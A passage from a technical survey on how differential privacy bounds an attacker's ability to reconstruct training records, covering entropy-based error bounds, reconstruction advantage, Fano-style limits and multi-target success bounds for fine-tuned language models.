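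The researchers then reduced the noise a thousandfold, so that some attacks would work, and ran Balle and colleagues' attack on logistic regression 10,000 times. The Fisher bound indicated well which images were vulnerable. The attack reconstructed the images with the most leakage perfectly and failed on those with the least. For some images the measured error was below the bound, which the researchers attribute to bias in the attack. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, the images with the highest leakage were ones that even people would find hard to classify. Fisher information can therefore help a developer find the records most at risk, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum error.

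### How much information the model contains

Bounds based on mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the target from seeing the model, can also cover biased attacks. Under ρ-zCDP, the mutual information is at most ρ.

To see why, fix the other training records. Let P_z be the distribution of models when the target is z, and let P̄ be the average of these distributions over the prior. The mutual information I is the average of KL(P_z‖P̄), where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the limit of the Rényi divergence as the order falls to 1. For any other distribution Q,

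average of KL(P_z‖Q) = I + KL(P̄‖Q).

The last term is never negative, so I is at most the average of KL(P_z‖Q). Let Q be the distribution of models trained with a fixed substitute for the target. Each P_z and Q then come from neighbouring datasets, so zCDP limits the Rényi divergence between them to ρα at every order α above 1. As α falls to 1, this becomes a limit of ρ on KL(P_z‖Q), and therefore on I. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove the same limit by averaging over every possible substitute. If Q is instead the distribution of models trained without the target, the proof works with an add-or-remove budget, so the developer doesn't need to quadruple ρ.

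Natural logarithms measure information in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The earlier run of 100 full-batch steps with σ = 6.9 has ρ = 1.05, so its model contains at most 1.5 bits about any one record on average. A random four-digit code contains about 13 bits, and a random nine-digit number contains about 30.

### Fano's inequality for secrets on a list

Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, use this limit to bound the chance of guessing a secret with M possible values. Their main tool is Fano's inequality, which concerns how much uncertainty remains after the attacker has guessed. Suppose the guess is wrong with probability t. To reveal the secret to someone who knows the guess, it is enough to say whether the guess is right and, if it isn't, which of the other M − 1 values is correct. The first message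 contains at most H(t) = −t log t − (1 − t) log(1 − t) nats, and the second at most log(M − 1). If all M values are equally likely, the uncertainty that remains after seeing the model is at least log M − ρ. Hence

log M − ρ ≤ H(t) + t log(M − 1).

The smallest t that satisfies this inequality is the lowest error rate any attacker can have. Binary search can find it, and the method also works for uneven priors. The table compares the resulting limits on the attacker's success with the earlier ones for the 100-step run.

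| Equally likely values | Fano bound | zCDP bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 78% | 57% |
| 10⁴ | 16% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 10⁹ | 6.2% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

The Fano bound is tighter than the zCDP bound for a shortlist of ten candidates but much looser for a nine-digit number. Mutual information is an average, so limiting it to 1.5 bits would still allow an algorithm to reveal all 30 bits of the number in one training run out of twenty. zCDP rules this out because it also limits Rényi divergence at higher orders. Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi derive a version of Fano's inequality for these higher orders, which gives a tighter bound than mutual information alone.

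For a secret with M equally likely values, the simple version of the bound limits the attacker's chance of success to at most about (ρ + log 2)/log M. The budget can therefore grow roughly in proportion to log M, or to the number of digits in the secret, while this limit stays fixed. For a ten-digit number, log M is about 23, and a budget of 11.5 limits the chance of success to 53%. The paper suggests that a budget of 23 for this number carries the same risk as a budget of 1 for membership inference. The bound provides almost no protection for the number at that budget and none against membership inference, so the comparison isn't evidence that 23 is safe.

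The researchers tested their method on a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The attacker knew everything about a patient except which of three variants of a gene they carried. Always guessing the most common variant would succeed for 36.7% of patients, and this baseline is κ. At an ε of about 2, which moderately reduced the model's accuracy, the bound limited the attacker's advantage, (success − κ)/(1 − κ), to about 10%, or a success rate of about 43%. The researchers calculated this bound from the three models that the patient's possible variants would produce, so it describes the risk to the patients in this dataset and isn't a worst-case guarantee.

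They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on one sentence ending in a secret token, a word or word fragment drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000. At a privacy budget of 6, the bound on the attacker's advantage was close to 50%. Over 1,000 runs, their attack did considerably worse than the bound allowed. They suspect the gap comes mainly from bounding the mutual information through Rényi DP instead of calculating it directly.

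### Attackers who see several models

An attacker may also see several models trained on the same data, each with fresh noise. Mukherjee and Lokam calculate how many such models an informed adversary needs to keep the expected squared error below β² for every possible target. If D is the largest distance between two records and n is the number of models, then

β² ≥ (D²/8) · (2(1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1))ⁿ.

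The proof considers two records at distance D and uses differential privacy to limit how well the attacker can tell them apart. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who wants a typical error of 1% of D needs at least 12 models. With ε = 8, the formula doesn't rule out achieving that error with one model.

The bound doesn't improve with the dimension d, because the proof uses only two candidate records. Its dependence on ε and δ can't be improved in general either, since Mukherjee and Lokam describe a form of randomised response that matches it up to a constant. They get a bound that grows with d by using metric DP, in which the allowed change in probabilities depends on the distance between the records. If replacing a record with one at distance r can multiply a probability by at most e^(εr), the attacker needs on the order of d/(ε²β²) models.

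### Why dimension helps

Under ordinary DP, a high dimension helps only if the attacker is uncertain in many directions. Balle and colleagues showed how much it can help by calculating the baseline success κ for two simple priors.

Suppose the attacker knows only that the record lies somewhere in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, with every point equally likely. A guess succeeds if it is within a distance η < 1 of the record. The points within η of any guess make up at most a fraction η^d of the ball's volume, so κ is at most η^d. With η = ½ and d = 3,072, log(1/κ) is about 2,129. Even a pure DP guarantee with ε = 1,000 then limits the attacker's success probability to e^(1,000 − 2,129), or about 10⁻⁴⁹⁰.

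In general, if the privacy budget (ε under pure DP or ρ under zCDP) grows more slowly than d, the attacker's chance of success falls exponentially with d. Balle and colleagues prove the same for a Gaussian prior centred on the attacker's best guess, provided the target's typical distance from that guess is at least 2η.

However, a random point in such a ball looks like static, and a real attacker knows that photographs don't look like that. For a realistic prior, the chance that a blind guess lands within η of the target may be very hard to calculate. The result also left open whether reconstruction becomes possible once the privacy budget is well above d.

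### The entropy bound

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues addressed both problems in September 2026. Their lower bound on the error replaces κ with the differential entropy of the target,

h(x) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx,

where p is the density of the prior. The more widely the prior spreads its probability, the higher the entropy. If x is uniform over a region, h(x) is the logarithm of the region's volume.

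The theorem requires the target x to be independent of the other records and to have finite differential entropy. Let x̂ be the attacker's reconstruction and D the expected squared distance between x and x̂. The proof has four steps.

1. The mutual information between the target and the model is at most ρ. The attacker calculates x̂ from the model and the known records, which adds no information about x, so I(x; x̂) is also at most ρ.
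2. By definition, I(x; x̂) = h(x) − h(x|x̂), where h(x|x̂) is the entropy of x that remains once x̂ is known. Subtracting the known x̂ only shifts the distribution, so h(x|x̂) = h(x − x̂|x̂). Forgetting x̂ can only increase the entropy, so this is at most h(x − x̂).
3. The error x − x̂ has an expected squared length of D. Among all random vectors with this property, a Gaussian with variance D/d in every direction has the highest entropy, which is (d/2) log(2πeD/d).
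4. Combining these steps gives h(x) − (d/2) log(2πeD/d) ≤ ρ.

Rearranging gives

D/d ≥ (1/(2πe)) · exp((2/d)(h(x) − ρ)).

The proof does not require the attack to be unbiased. It also does not depend on the type of model, so the result applies to every ρ-zCDP algorithm.

If the target is Gaussian with variance v in every direction, its entropy is (d/2) log(2πev), and the bound becomes

D/(dv) ≥ e^(−2ρ/d).

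The left side is the relative error, which is the squared error divided by the squared error of guessing the mean, the best guess without access to the model. For a record with 3,072 dimensions and ρ = 1.05, this error is at least 99.93%, so access to the model hardly helps. At ρ = 3,072, which converts to an ε of about 3,450 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the lower bound is e⁻², or 13.5%.

The bound is somewhat weaker for other distributions. If each pixel is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the entropy h(x) is 0 and the squared error per pixel is at least 0.0585 · e^(−2ρ/d). Guessing mid-grey for every pixel gives an error of 1/12, or 0.083, so even with a tiny privacy budget the bound guarantees only 70% of that error. But as ρ grows, the bound weakens far more slowly than the Rényi formula of Guo, Karrer and colleagues. At ρ = 10 and d = 3,072, the entropy bound is still 0.058, while the older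 formula gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The older formula also covers only unbiased attacks.

Real pixels take only 256 values, so they have no density. Adding a random amount to each pixel, up to half a step in either direction, gives the target a density and changes the squared error by only about 10⁻⁶ per pixel.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also converted Balle and colleagues' earlier bound into a limit on the squared error for d = 20. Their own bound was tighter for Gaussian targets. For uniform targets, it was tighter except when ρ/d was close to 0.

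### An attack that works above the threshold

A weak lower bound on the error doesn't prove that reconstruction is possible. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues therefore analyse an attack on private linear regression, which predicts a label as a weighted sum of a record's features. The developer finds the weights that minimise a loss that caps each record's influence and includes a regularisation term to keep the weights small, then adds Gaussian noise to them. This method is known as output perturbation.

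As in the exact attack on logistic regression, the attacker adds up the known records' gradients and the regularisation term. Without noise, the sum would be the target's features multiplied by an unknown number. The attacker sees only the noisy weights, so the sum points roughly in the target's direction. The attacker then rescales it to the usual length of a record.

Let R be the maximum length of a record and c the cap on the multiplier in its gradient. The target contributes a vector of length on the order of cR. The developer must add enough noise to hide a change of this size in any of d directions, so the noise in the sum has length on the order of cR√(d/ρ). The relative squared error is therefore at most a constant times d/ρ, with high probability. The proof assumes enough regularisation, a small enough cap and at least on the order of d training records. The labels must also contain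 some randomness, because a record whose label the model predicts perfectly has zero gradient and cannot be recovered.

This attack can't distinguish an image from its negative, and the theorem gives the error for the better choice of sign and scale. This is a small concession because the attacker would have only two versions to inspect.

The two results place the threshold for this kind of model at a ρ of about d. No attack can reconstruct a target with enough entropy when ρ is well below d, and this attack succeeds when ρ is well above it. Above the threshold, the lower bound on the error is still far smaller than the error this attack achieves. At ρ = 10d, the bound for a Gaussian target is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, while the attack's error is on the order of 0.1.

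The researchers first tested the attack on synthetic data with between 10 and 10,000 dimensions and budgets from 0.1 to 100,000. The attack began to succeed at ρ ≈ d for every dimension d, and the curves of error against ρ/d coincided. They then trained a model to distinguish elephants from pandas in ImageNet photographs reduced to sizes from 2 × 2 to 64 × 64 pixels. The same pattern appeared, although photographs don't satisfy the theory's assumptions. Each point on the curves averages only three attacks for synthetic data and six for photographs, so the experiments are better evidence for the location of the threshold than for any particular error rate.

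Nobody has proved a matching attack for neural networks or DP-SGD. The gradient attack of Hayes and colleagues provides a rough comparison. Setting ρ = d gives an ε of about 970 for MNIST and 3,450 for CIFAR-10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Both values fall within the ranges where that attack began to work, but the ranges are wide. For a neural network, a budget above d means the entropy bound no longer offers much protection, but it doesn't establish that an attack exists.

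### Counting only the directions that vary

An attacker is usually less uncertain about an image than its number of pixels suggests. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so a few broad patterns account for much of the variation between photographs. The effective dimension s is the number of independent directions in which the data really vary.

If all the records lie in an s-dimensional subspace that the attacker knows, the attacker can discard the part of the noisy reconstruction that lies outside it. This removes most of the noise without removing any of the target. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove that the attack's relative error then falls to the order of s/ρ, and that the entropy bound holds with s in place of d. If the target is Gaussian within the subspace, with equal variance in all s directions, the relative error is at least e^(−2ρ/s).

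| ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Minimum error, d = 3,072 | Minimum error, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 8 | 99.93% | 81% |
| 10 | 31 | 99.4% | 13.5% |
| 100 | 168 | 94% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 3,072 | 3,450 | 13.5% | effectively 0 |

At ρ = 100, an attacker who knew the ten directions might recover nearly everything, even though a developer who counted pixels would conclude that the attacker could learn almost nothing. An informed adversary can estimate these directions from the other training records with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

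The researchers did this with CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and trucks, keeping between 10 and 1,000 directions. The attack's error depended on ρ/s, as the theory predicts. But with only ten directions, the error stopped falling at large budgets, because ten directions can't represent all the detail in a photograph.

Real data seldom lie exactly in a subspace, so there may be no single correct value of s. But the lower bound holds for the part of the target in any fixed subspace, so a developer can try several subspaces and use the strongest result. Suppose a Gaussian target has 3,072 independent directions, ten with variance 1 and the rest with variance 0.0001. At ρ = 1.05, the bound for all 3,072 directions guarantees an error of only 3% of the total variance, while the bound for the first ten guarantees 79%. At ρ = 100, the bound for the first ten is practically zero, but the bound for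 all the directions still guarantees 2.9%, which is nearly all the variance outside those ten. An attacker might then recover the broad outline of an image but not its texture.

Photographs may also lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than any flat subspace that contains them. The general entropy bound still applies, but to use it the developer would need to estimate the entropy of realistic photographs, which is hard. Extending the attack to curved surfaces remains future work.

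### Small secrets in large records

As the licence-plate example showed, squared error can miss a small but important detail. The 100-step run with ρ = 1.05 guarantees a relative error of at least 99.93% for a Gaussian record with 3,072 dimensions. But the information limit behind this guarantee is 1.5 bits, and a yes-or-no diagnosis contains at most one bit. The bound therefore doesn't rule out an attacker learning from the model whether a scan shows a tumour, and nothing else about the image.

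The bound also applies to the error averaged over training runs, so it allows an attack that recovers the whole image in 0.06% of runs and guesses the mean in the rest. Such an attack would have a relative error of about 99.94%.

For a sensitive detail, the developer should instead calculate reconstruction robustness for that detail alone. If the detail is a yes-or-no diagnosis and the attacker initially considers both answers equally likely, the exact bound for the 100-step run limits the attacker's chance of guessing correctly to 93%.

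## Allowing for what the attacker already knows about the person

An attacker who names a patient's diagnosis correctly 90% of the time may have learned nothing from the patient's record. The attacker may already know facts about the patient that suggest the diagnosis, or may rely on a pattern that holds across the population. Either one raises the success rate without any leak from the record, so a developer has to allow for both before treating the rate as a measure of harm.

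### Patterns in the population

*Analysis and Measurement of Attack Resilience of Differential Privacy* (Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and Strufe, 2024) uses a classic example about smoking. Suppose a model trained on medical records shows that 90% of smokers have cancer. An attacker who knows that Alice smokes concludes that she probably has cancer. This conclusion would be just as sound if the model had not been trained on Alice's record, because the pattern comes from thousands of other people.

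DP doesn't prevent this inference, because it limits only how much one record can change the model. Training produces nearly the same model with or without Alice's record, and both versions show the link between smoking and cancer. A developer could prevent the inference only by hiding that link, but the purpose of training the model is to find such links.

*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) compares three ways of judging risk. The first measures the absolute risk after a release, the second compares an attacker's beliefs before and after it, and the third compares the release with what would have happened without the person's data. Only the third, which differential privacy uses, separates the person's own contribution from everyone else's.

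The example also shows how easy it is to misapply a reconstruction bound. An attacker who has never heard of the link might think Alice is 50% likely to have cancer. With ε = 0.1, the basic bound seems to limit the attacker's success to 55%, yet the attacker ends up right about 90% of smokers. The records aren't independent for this attacker, because each smoker's record is evidence about the other smokers. κ therefore has to include what the other records reveal, which makes it 90% for a smoker. Under the odds bound, training on Alice's record can raise that to at most 90.9%.

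Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy*, measured how well an attacker can do from population patterns alone. They trained a separate classifier on 49,000 records to predict one sensitive field from the others, then applied it to people outside those records. Without using the model under attack, the classifier scored 81% when predicting race (eight categories) in census data and 73% when predicting ethnicity (two categories) in Texas hospital records. Anyone who treated these success rates as a measure of leakage would conclude that any model was dangerous.

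A generous definition of success has the same effect. In another of their experiments, the secret was how many hours a week someone worked, from 0 to 100. If a guess within 100 hours of the true value counts as a success, every attack succeeds.

### Facts about the target

The same paper argues that published ReRo bounds fail when the attacker knows something about the particular target. The definition of ReRo lets the attacker use the prior and the other records, but not a fact that varies from target to target, such as the colour of a car whose licence plate the attacker wants.

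The basic proof depends on this restriction because κ is the success rate of the best single guess when the same guess is used for everybody. An attacker who knows each target's surname can make a different blind guess for each target and be right far more often.

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues tested this by repeating an experiment of Hayes and colleagues on MNIST. They trained with DP-SGD for 100 full-batch steps, with a clipping norm of 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The attacker knew 999 of the 1,000 training images, and the last was one of eight equally likely candidates, so κ was 12.5%. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each candidate, at three levels of knowledge:

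| What the attacker knows about the target | Measured success against the published bound |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Below it |
| The label, meaning which digit the image shows | Above it |
| The whole image | Above it |

With the whole image, the success rate was over 60% even at ε = 4 or less. For κ = 12.5%, the exact bound at ε = 4 is about 41%. A second dataset, of clothing images, gave similar results.

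The attacker in the last row already has the image and could "reconstruct" it every time by naming it. The attack in the experiment scored lower because it named the image only when evidence from the model made it more likely that the image was in the training data. This is a membership test, so a bound on reconstructing an unknown image does not apply to it.

### Reconstruction advantage

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues propose a different measure, reconstruction advantage (RAD). It takes the attack's success rate and subtracts what the same attack would achieve if another record took the target's place in training. Let Z₁ be the target and Z₀ an independent draw from the same prior, and let a(Z₁) be what the attacker knows about the target. Then

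RAD = Pr[ℓ(Z₁, A(θ₁, a(Z₁))) ≤ η] − Pr[ℓ(Z₁, A(θ₀, a(Z₁))) ≤ η],

where θ₁ is a model trained on D₋ and Z₁, and θ₀ is a model trained on D₋ and Z₀. The attacker tries to reconstruct Z₁ both times, with the same side information. In the smoking example, the attacker is right about 90% of smokers in both cases, so RAD is about zero. It is exactly zero for the attacks on the census and hospital data, and for an attacker who always names an image already in hand.

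The two draws coincide with probability κ_π. When they do, both terms describe the same situation, so RAD cannot exceed 1 − κ_π. If m records are equally likely, κ_π is 1/m.

A worst-case bound on RAD follows from the definition of DP in a few steps.

1. Fix both records, z₁ and z₀. If they are the same, the difference between the two success rates is zero.
2. If they differ, the two training sets differ in one record. The side information is a(z₁) in both cases, so the attack succeeds when the model falls in some set E. Let P be the probability of E when training on z₁, and Q its probability when training on z₀.
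3. Applying DP to E gives P ≤ e^ε·Q + δ. Applying it to the models outside E, with the datasets the other way round, gives 1 − Q ≤ e^ε(1 − P) + δ.
4. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives P − Q ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

The records differ with probability 1 − κ_π, so on average

RAD ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1) · (1 − κ_π).

If the attack is randomized, the same argument holds for each possible outcome of its random choices. The bound uses a replace-one budget and, with a negligible δ, gives the following limits.

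| Equally likely records | Largest possible RAD | Bound at ε = 1 | Bound at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 23% | 49.97% |
| 10 | 90% | 42% | 89.94% |
| 10⁴ | 99.99% | 46% | 99.92% |

At ε = 8 the worst-case bound rules out almost nothing. Even at ε = 1, it allows an attacker's gain of 46 percentage points on a four-digit licence plate. For an attacker with no side information, the same paper proves that the gain is at most κ(e^ε − 1) + δ, which is about 0.02 points in this example when δ is negligible. The worst-case bound is much weaker because it also covers an attacker who already has the whole record and only wants to confirm that it was in the data. It is in effect a bound on membership inference, so it is no tighter for secrets that are hard to guess.

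A developer who knows the noise distribution can calculate a tighter limit on P − Q. The largest possible value of P − Q is the total variation distance between the two output distributions, which is at most 2Φ(μ/2) − 1 for μ-GDP. For Gaussian noise that only just satisfies (8, 10⁻⁵)-DP, μ is about 1.67 and the limit is about 60%, compared with 99.93% from ε alone. For (1, 10⁻⁵)-DP, the limit is 11% instead of 46%.

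For full-batch DP-SGD, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues set μ = √T/σ in this formula. The bound uses a replace-one budget, so a developer who defines σ relative to the clipping norm should use 2√T/σ instead.

### The best attack for given side information

A developer who can say what the attacker knows can get a tighter limit. Suppose p(θ|z) is the probability that training produces the model θ when the target is z, and p(θ) is the average of that probability over the prior. The difference, w(θ, z) = p(θ|z) − p(θ), is positive when seeing θ makes z more likely. Given a model θ and a fact x about the target, the best attack works as follows.

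1. List every record that fits x.
2. For each possible guess, find the listed records for which it would be acceptable and add up w(θ, z) times the prior probability of z.
3. Choose the guess with the highest total.

Adding up these highest totals over all models and all values of x gives the bound:

RAD ≤ Σ_θ Σ_x max over guesses of Σ π_z·w(θ, z).

The innermost sum covers the same records as in step 2. For continuous models and data, integrals replace the sums. Any attack's RAD is made up of these totals, one for each combination of θ and x. The best attack picks the largest total every time, so no other attack can beat it and the bound can't be improved.

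With ten equally likely values and ε = 1, randomised response reports the true value 23.2% of the time, which is 13.2 points better than a blind guess. This matches the tight bound, while the worst-case bound is 42 points. Optimal unary encoding, another method for collecting categorical data, turns the value into a string of bits with a single 1 and then randomises each bit. The bit for the true value stays 1 only half the time, so RAD never exceeds 50%, however large ε becomes.

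The tight bound has no simple formula for DP-SGD, so a developer has to estimate it by simulation. In the MNIST experiment, the worst-case bound held at all three levels of knowledge. For attackers who knew the label or the whole image, the measured advantage came close to that bound.

### Conditioning the prior

A defender of ReRo could reply that the theorems hold but the experiment used the wrong κ. An attacker who knows a fact about the target no longer has the original prior, so κ should reflect what the attacker is still uncertain about. The basic proof still holds with this change. The steps below are derived from the definitions, not quoted from the literature.

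1. Suppose the attacker knows that a(Z) = x. The target now follows π_x, which is the prior restricted to records that fit x.
2. Everyone in this group has the same side information, so the attack is once again a function of the model alone, as ReRo requires. Let κ_x be the success rate of the best blind guess within the group. By the basic bound, the attack succeeds with probability at most κ_x·e^ε + δ.
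3. Average over the possible values of x, weighted by how likely each one is. The overall success rate is at most κ̄e^ε + δ, where κ̄ is the average of κ_x.

The limit based on the trade-off function also still holds. Within each group, the attacker succeeds with probability at most 1 − f(κ_x). This bound is concave in κ_x, so its average is at most 1 − f(κ̄).

In the MNIST experiment, a group of n images out of eight has probability n/8, and a blind guess within it succeeds with probability 1/n, so each group adds 1/8 to κ̄. If the eight images showed six different digits, an attacker who knew the label would have a κ̄ of 6/8, or 75%, instead of 12.5%. An attacker who knew the whole image would have a κ̄ of 100%, so the bound would also be 100% and no success rate could exceed it. The measurements show what happens when someone applies the theorems with a κ that leaves out part of what the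 attacker knows, so they don't refute the theorems.

This is still a serious problem in practice because the published formulas use the unconditional κ. If a witness remembers the first two digits of a licence plate, κ̄ is 1% instead of 0.01%, and with ε = 1 the limit on reconstructing the plate rises from 0.027% to 2.7%. *Beyond the Worst Case* (2025) also found that the baseline matters. It studied attackers who know some columns of a table and try to reconstruct the rest of each person's row, as well as attackers who extract personal information from language models. When some values of a secret were more likely than others, the absolute risk depended heavily on the attacker's chance of success beforehand. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) makes a related point about tests that allow the attacker to output only certain records. The blind guess should come from the same list, because otherwise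 a high success rate may reflect the test more than the model.

An average can also understate the risk to the people most exposed. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues point out that an attacker learns much less from the surname Smith than from the surname Sainthorpe-Burton. Suppose the target is one of 1,000 equally likely people, who have 100 different surnames between them. By the same calculation as for the images, κ̄ is 100/1,000, or 10%. But if 100 of these people are called Smith, κ_x for a Smith is only 1%, while for the only Sainthorpe-Burton it is 100%. A developer who wants to protect people with rare surnames should calculate the bound from those people's κ_x. For the only Sainthorpe-Burton, no amount of noise would help, because the attacker can already identify the person from the surname.

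Conditioning also doesn't make ReRo measure membership inference. Once the attacker has the whole record, κ̄ is 100% and the bound is uninformative, even if the model reveals whether the record was in the training data. RAD accounts for that leak. If membership is sensitive, as it is for the patients of an HIV clinic, a developer needs RAD or an ordinary membership bound alongside the reconstruction bound.

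### Letting the attack set its own baseline

Choosing a baseline is harder when the attacker's goal is to recover any one record in the dataset. In *Data Reconstruction*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) imagine a large collection of images in which each one is the Mona Lisa with probability ½ and otherwise a photo of a random citizen. An attacker who outputs the Mona Lisa will almost certainly match something in the collection. If this blind guess sets the baseline at nearly 100%, no attack can count as a success, even one that recovers a private photo.

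One solution would be to count a match only if the same output would rarely match a fresh dataset from the same source. This requires a threshold for "rarely", and Cohen and colleagues show that no single threshold suits every case. If a dataset contains the Mona Lisa half of the time, the threshold has to be below ½ to exclude a match with the painting. But if the data are random bits and the attacker tries to guess the value of any one bit, every guess matches a fresh dataset half of the time. A threshold below ½ would then exclude all of these guesses and make every algorithm look safe.

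Their own definition, Narcissus resiliency, compares the attack with itself. Let S be the real dataset and T a fresh one from the same distribution. The attacker sees only the output of the algorithm on S and produces a guess z. The algorithm is resilient if, for every attacker,

Pr[z matches S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[z matches T] + δ.

An attacker gains nothing by outputting the Mona Lisa, because it matches both datasets about equally often. The same is true of population patterns, which hold in both datasets. But a private photo of someone in S is unlikely to match T, so an attacker who recovers such photos often enough violates the inequality.

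RAD makes a similar comparison but takes the difference between the two success rates, whereas Narcissus resiliency mainly limits their ratio. This can matter a great deal when successes are rare. An attack that matches the real data once in a thousand attempts and fresh data once in a million has an advantage of only 0.1 percentage points, but its ratio is 1,000. With a small δ, Narcissus resiliency would allow this attack only if ε were at least nearly 7.

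The definition includes both DP and resistance to membership inference as special cases, given suitable choices of what counts as a match. Other choices make it weaker than DP. Cohen and colleagues give an example of an algorithm that estimates a count without any randomness, so it can't be differentially private. It satisfies their definition for a natural kind of reconstruction when the records are independent draws from one distribution. Satisfying the definition therefore guarantees protection only against reconstructions that count as matches under the chosen rule.

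Someone who attacks a finished model has only one model and one dataset, so there are no probabilities to compare. For this case, Cohen and colleagues define extraction by the length of computer programs. A record is extractable if a short program can produce it, or something close enough, from the model, but any program that does so without the model must be much longer. A short program can print "34" a thousand times without a model, so getting that string from a model doesn't count as extraction. A short program can't produce a long, irregular passage on its own, so if it does so with the model, the passage must come from the model.

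No general method can compute the length of the shortest program that generates a given record. An investigator can instead run several compression programs on the record and check that the results are all much longer than the attack program. This is evidence that no program as short as the attack generates the record by itself, but it can be wrong, because no practical compressor can shorten some strings that a short program generates.

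### Whether the output is a real training record

An attacker who doesn't know what was in the training data also has to decide whether to believe a reconstruction. Balle and colleagues' attack produced realistic digits from DP models, but not the ones it was meant to reconstruct. In *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022), Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues prove a limit on how confident such an attacker can be.

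They assume that the developer starts with a pool of possible records and includes each one in the training data independently, with probability p. Suppose an attack outputs something close to a record x from the pool. The output is a function of the model, so an attacker who takes it as proof that x was in the training data is performing membership inference. Under pure DP, the output can raise the odds that x was in the data by a factor of at most e^ε, so

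Pr[x was in the training data | the output] ≤ 1/(1 + e^(−ε)(1 − p)/p).

With ε = 2 and p = 1%, the limit is 6.9%, so however convincing the reconstruction looks, there is at least a 93% chance that the developer never trained on that record. The limit weakens quickly as ε or p grows, reaching 88% for ε = 2 and p = 50%, and 97% for ε = 8 and p = 1%. It gives no protection to a developer who trains on the whole pool.

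For (ε, δ)-DP, the limit also depends on s, the probability that the attack outputs something close to x when x was in the training data. The term e^(−ε)(1 − p)/p is multiplied by 1 − δ/s. With δ = 10⁻⁵, this makes almost no difference if s is 1%. If s is 2 × 10⁻⁵, the limit in the first example rises from 6.9% to 13%, and if s is 10⁻⁵ or less, there is no limit.

Thudi and colleagues use a one-step example to show that some condition of this kind is unavoidable. They add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4.04 to a single weight, which is enough for (1, 10⁻⁵)-DP. One training record is present half of the time and lowers the weight by 1 when it is. An attacker who waits for an extremely low weight before guessing that the record was present can be as close to certain as they like. But 99% certainty requires a weight more than 18 standard deviations below its average, which in practice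 never happens.

An output can harm a person even if their record probably wasn't in the training data. The attacker may have inferred a true fact about them from a population pattern, as in the smoking example, and they may suffer the same consequences as if the developer had trained on their record.

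## Counting many targets and guessable secrets in language models

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a language model on one message from each of a million customers, and each message contains a random six-digit code. A blind guess at a customer's code is right with probability κ = 10⁻⁶. If training satisfies pure DP with ε = 2, the odds bound limits an attacker's chance of reconstructing any particular code to about 0.0007%. A single customer can reasonably ignore that risk, but the bank has to consider all million customers. An attacker who makes one guess per customer could get up to about 7.4 codes right on average, compared with 1 by guessing blind. This limit rises quickly with ε, to about 148 codes at ε = 5 and 2,970 at ε = 8.

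### A limit on the number of successes

An algorithm that exposed all million codes in one training run out of 135,000 and none in the others would also average 7.4. Marika Swanberg and colleagues rule this out for pure DP in *Beyond the Worst Case* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026). Their theorem limits the whole distribution of the number of successes as well as its average.

The attacker has n targets. Each person's record comes from its own prior, which can differ from other people's. After seeing the model θ, the attacker produces a list of guesses. Let p_i be the probability that these guesses would succeed against a fresh record from person i's prior, in other words by luck. If training satisfies ε-DP under the replace-one convention, then for every model θ and every number v,

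Pr[at least v successes | θ] ≤ Pr[S₁ + … + S_n ≥ v],

where S₁, …, S_n are independent coin flips. S_i equals 1 with probability

β_i = p_i·e^ε / (1 − p_i + p_i·e^ε)

and 0 otherwise. β_i is the odds bound for a single target. In the bank's case, the sum of the coin flips averages 7.4 and exceeds 14 less than 1% of the time, so the attacker gets more than 14 codes right with a probability below 1%.

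The proof takes the targets one at a time.

1. Fix the model, and therefore the attacker's guesses.
2. Suppose someone reveals the true records of the first i − 1 people. The records are independent, so these say nothing about person i. Before considering the evidence from the model, the guess about person i is still right with probability p_i.
3. Replacing person i's record changes the probability of this model by a factor of at most e^ε. By the same use of Bayes' rule as in the odds bound, the evidence from the model can raise p_i to at most β_i.
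4. The guess about person i therefore succeeds no more often than a coin with probability β_i, whatever happened to the people before. Adding the people one by one gives the theorem.

Since the limit holds for every possible model, the attacker can't be more than 0.0007% sure of any single code. Seven of the million guesses may be right, but the attacker can't tell which ones without another check, such as trying the codes on the customers' accounts.

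As with a single target, randomised response reaches this limit exactly when the codes are equally likely.

### What the theorem assumes

The targets' records must be independent. If two customers are married and share a code, revealing one record in step 2 reveals the other, and the second person's p_i rises to 100%. The same problem arises when one person's secret appears in several records. The training data may contain any number of non-target records, which the attacker can know or even have chosen.

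The measure of success must also be a sum over people, where each person contributes 1 or 0 depending only on that person's record and the attacker's guesses. Examples are the number of passwords recovered exactly and the number of ages guessed to within five years. The attacker may submit more guesses than there are people, in which case p_i is the chance that at least one of them fits person i. Goals that depend on several records at once, such as working out which employee earns the most, aren't covered, and finding bounds for them is still an open problem.

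### The extra term for Gaussian noise

DP-SGD satisfies (ε, δ)-DP rather than pure DP, so its limit has an extra term. The simplest version adds nδ to the probability on the right-hand side, because an algorithm that publishes each record with probability δ can expose at least one of n records with probability almost nδ.

With a million customers and δ = 10⁻⁵, nδ is 10, which is useless as a limit on a probability. To use this version, a developer needs δ well below 1/n. With δ = 10⁻⁹, nδ adds only 0.1 percentage points, and the chance of more than 14 successes is still at most about 1%.

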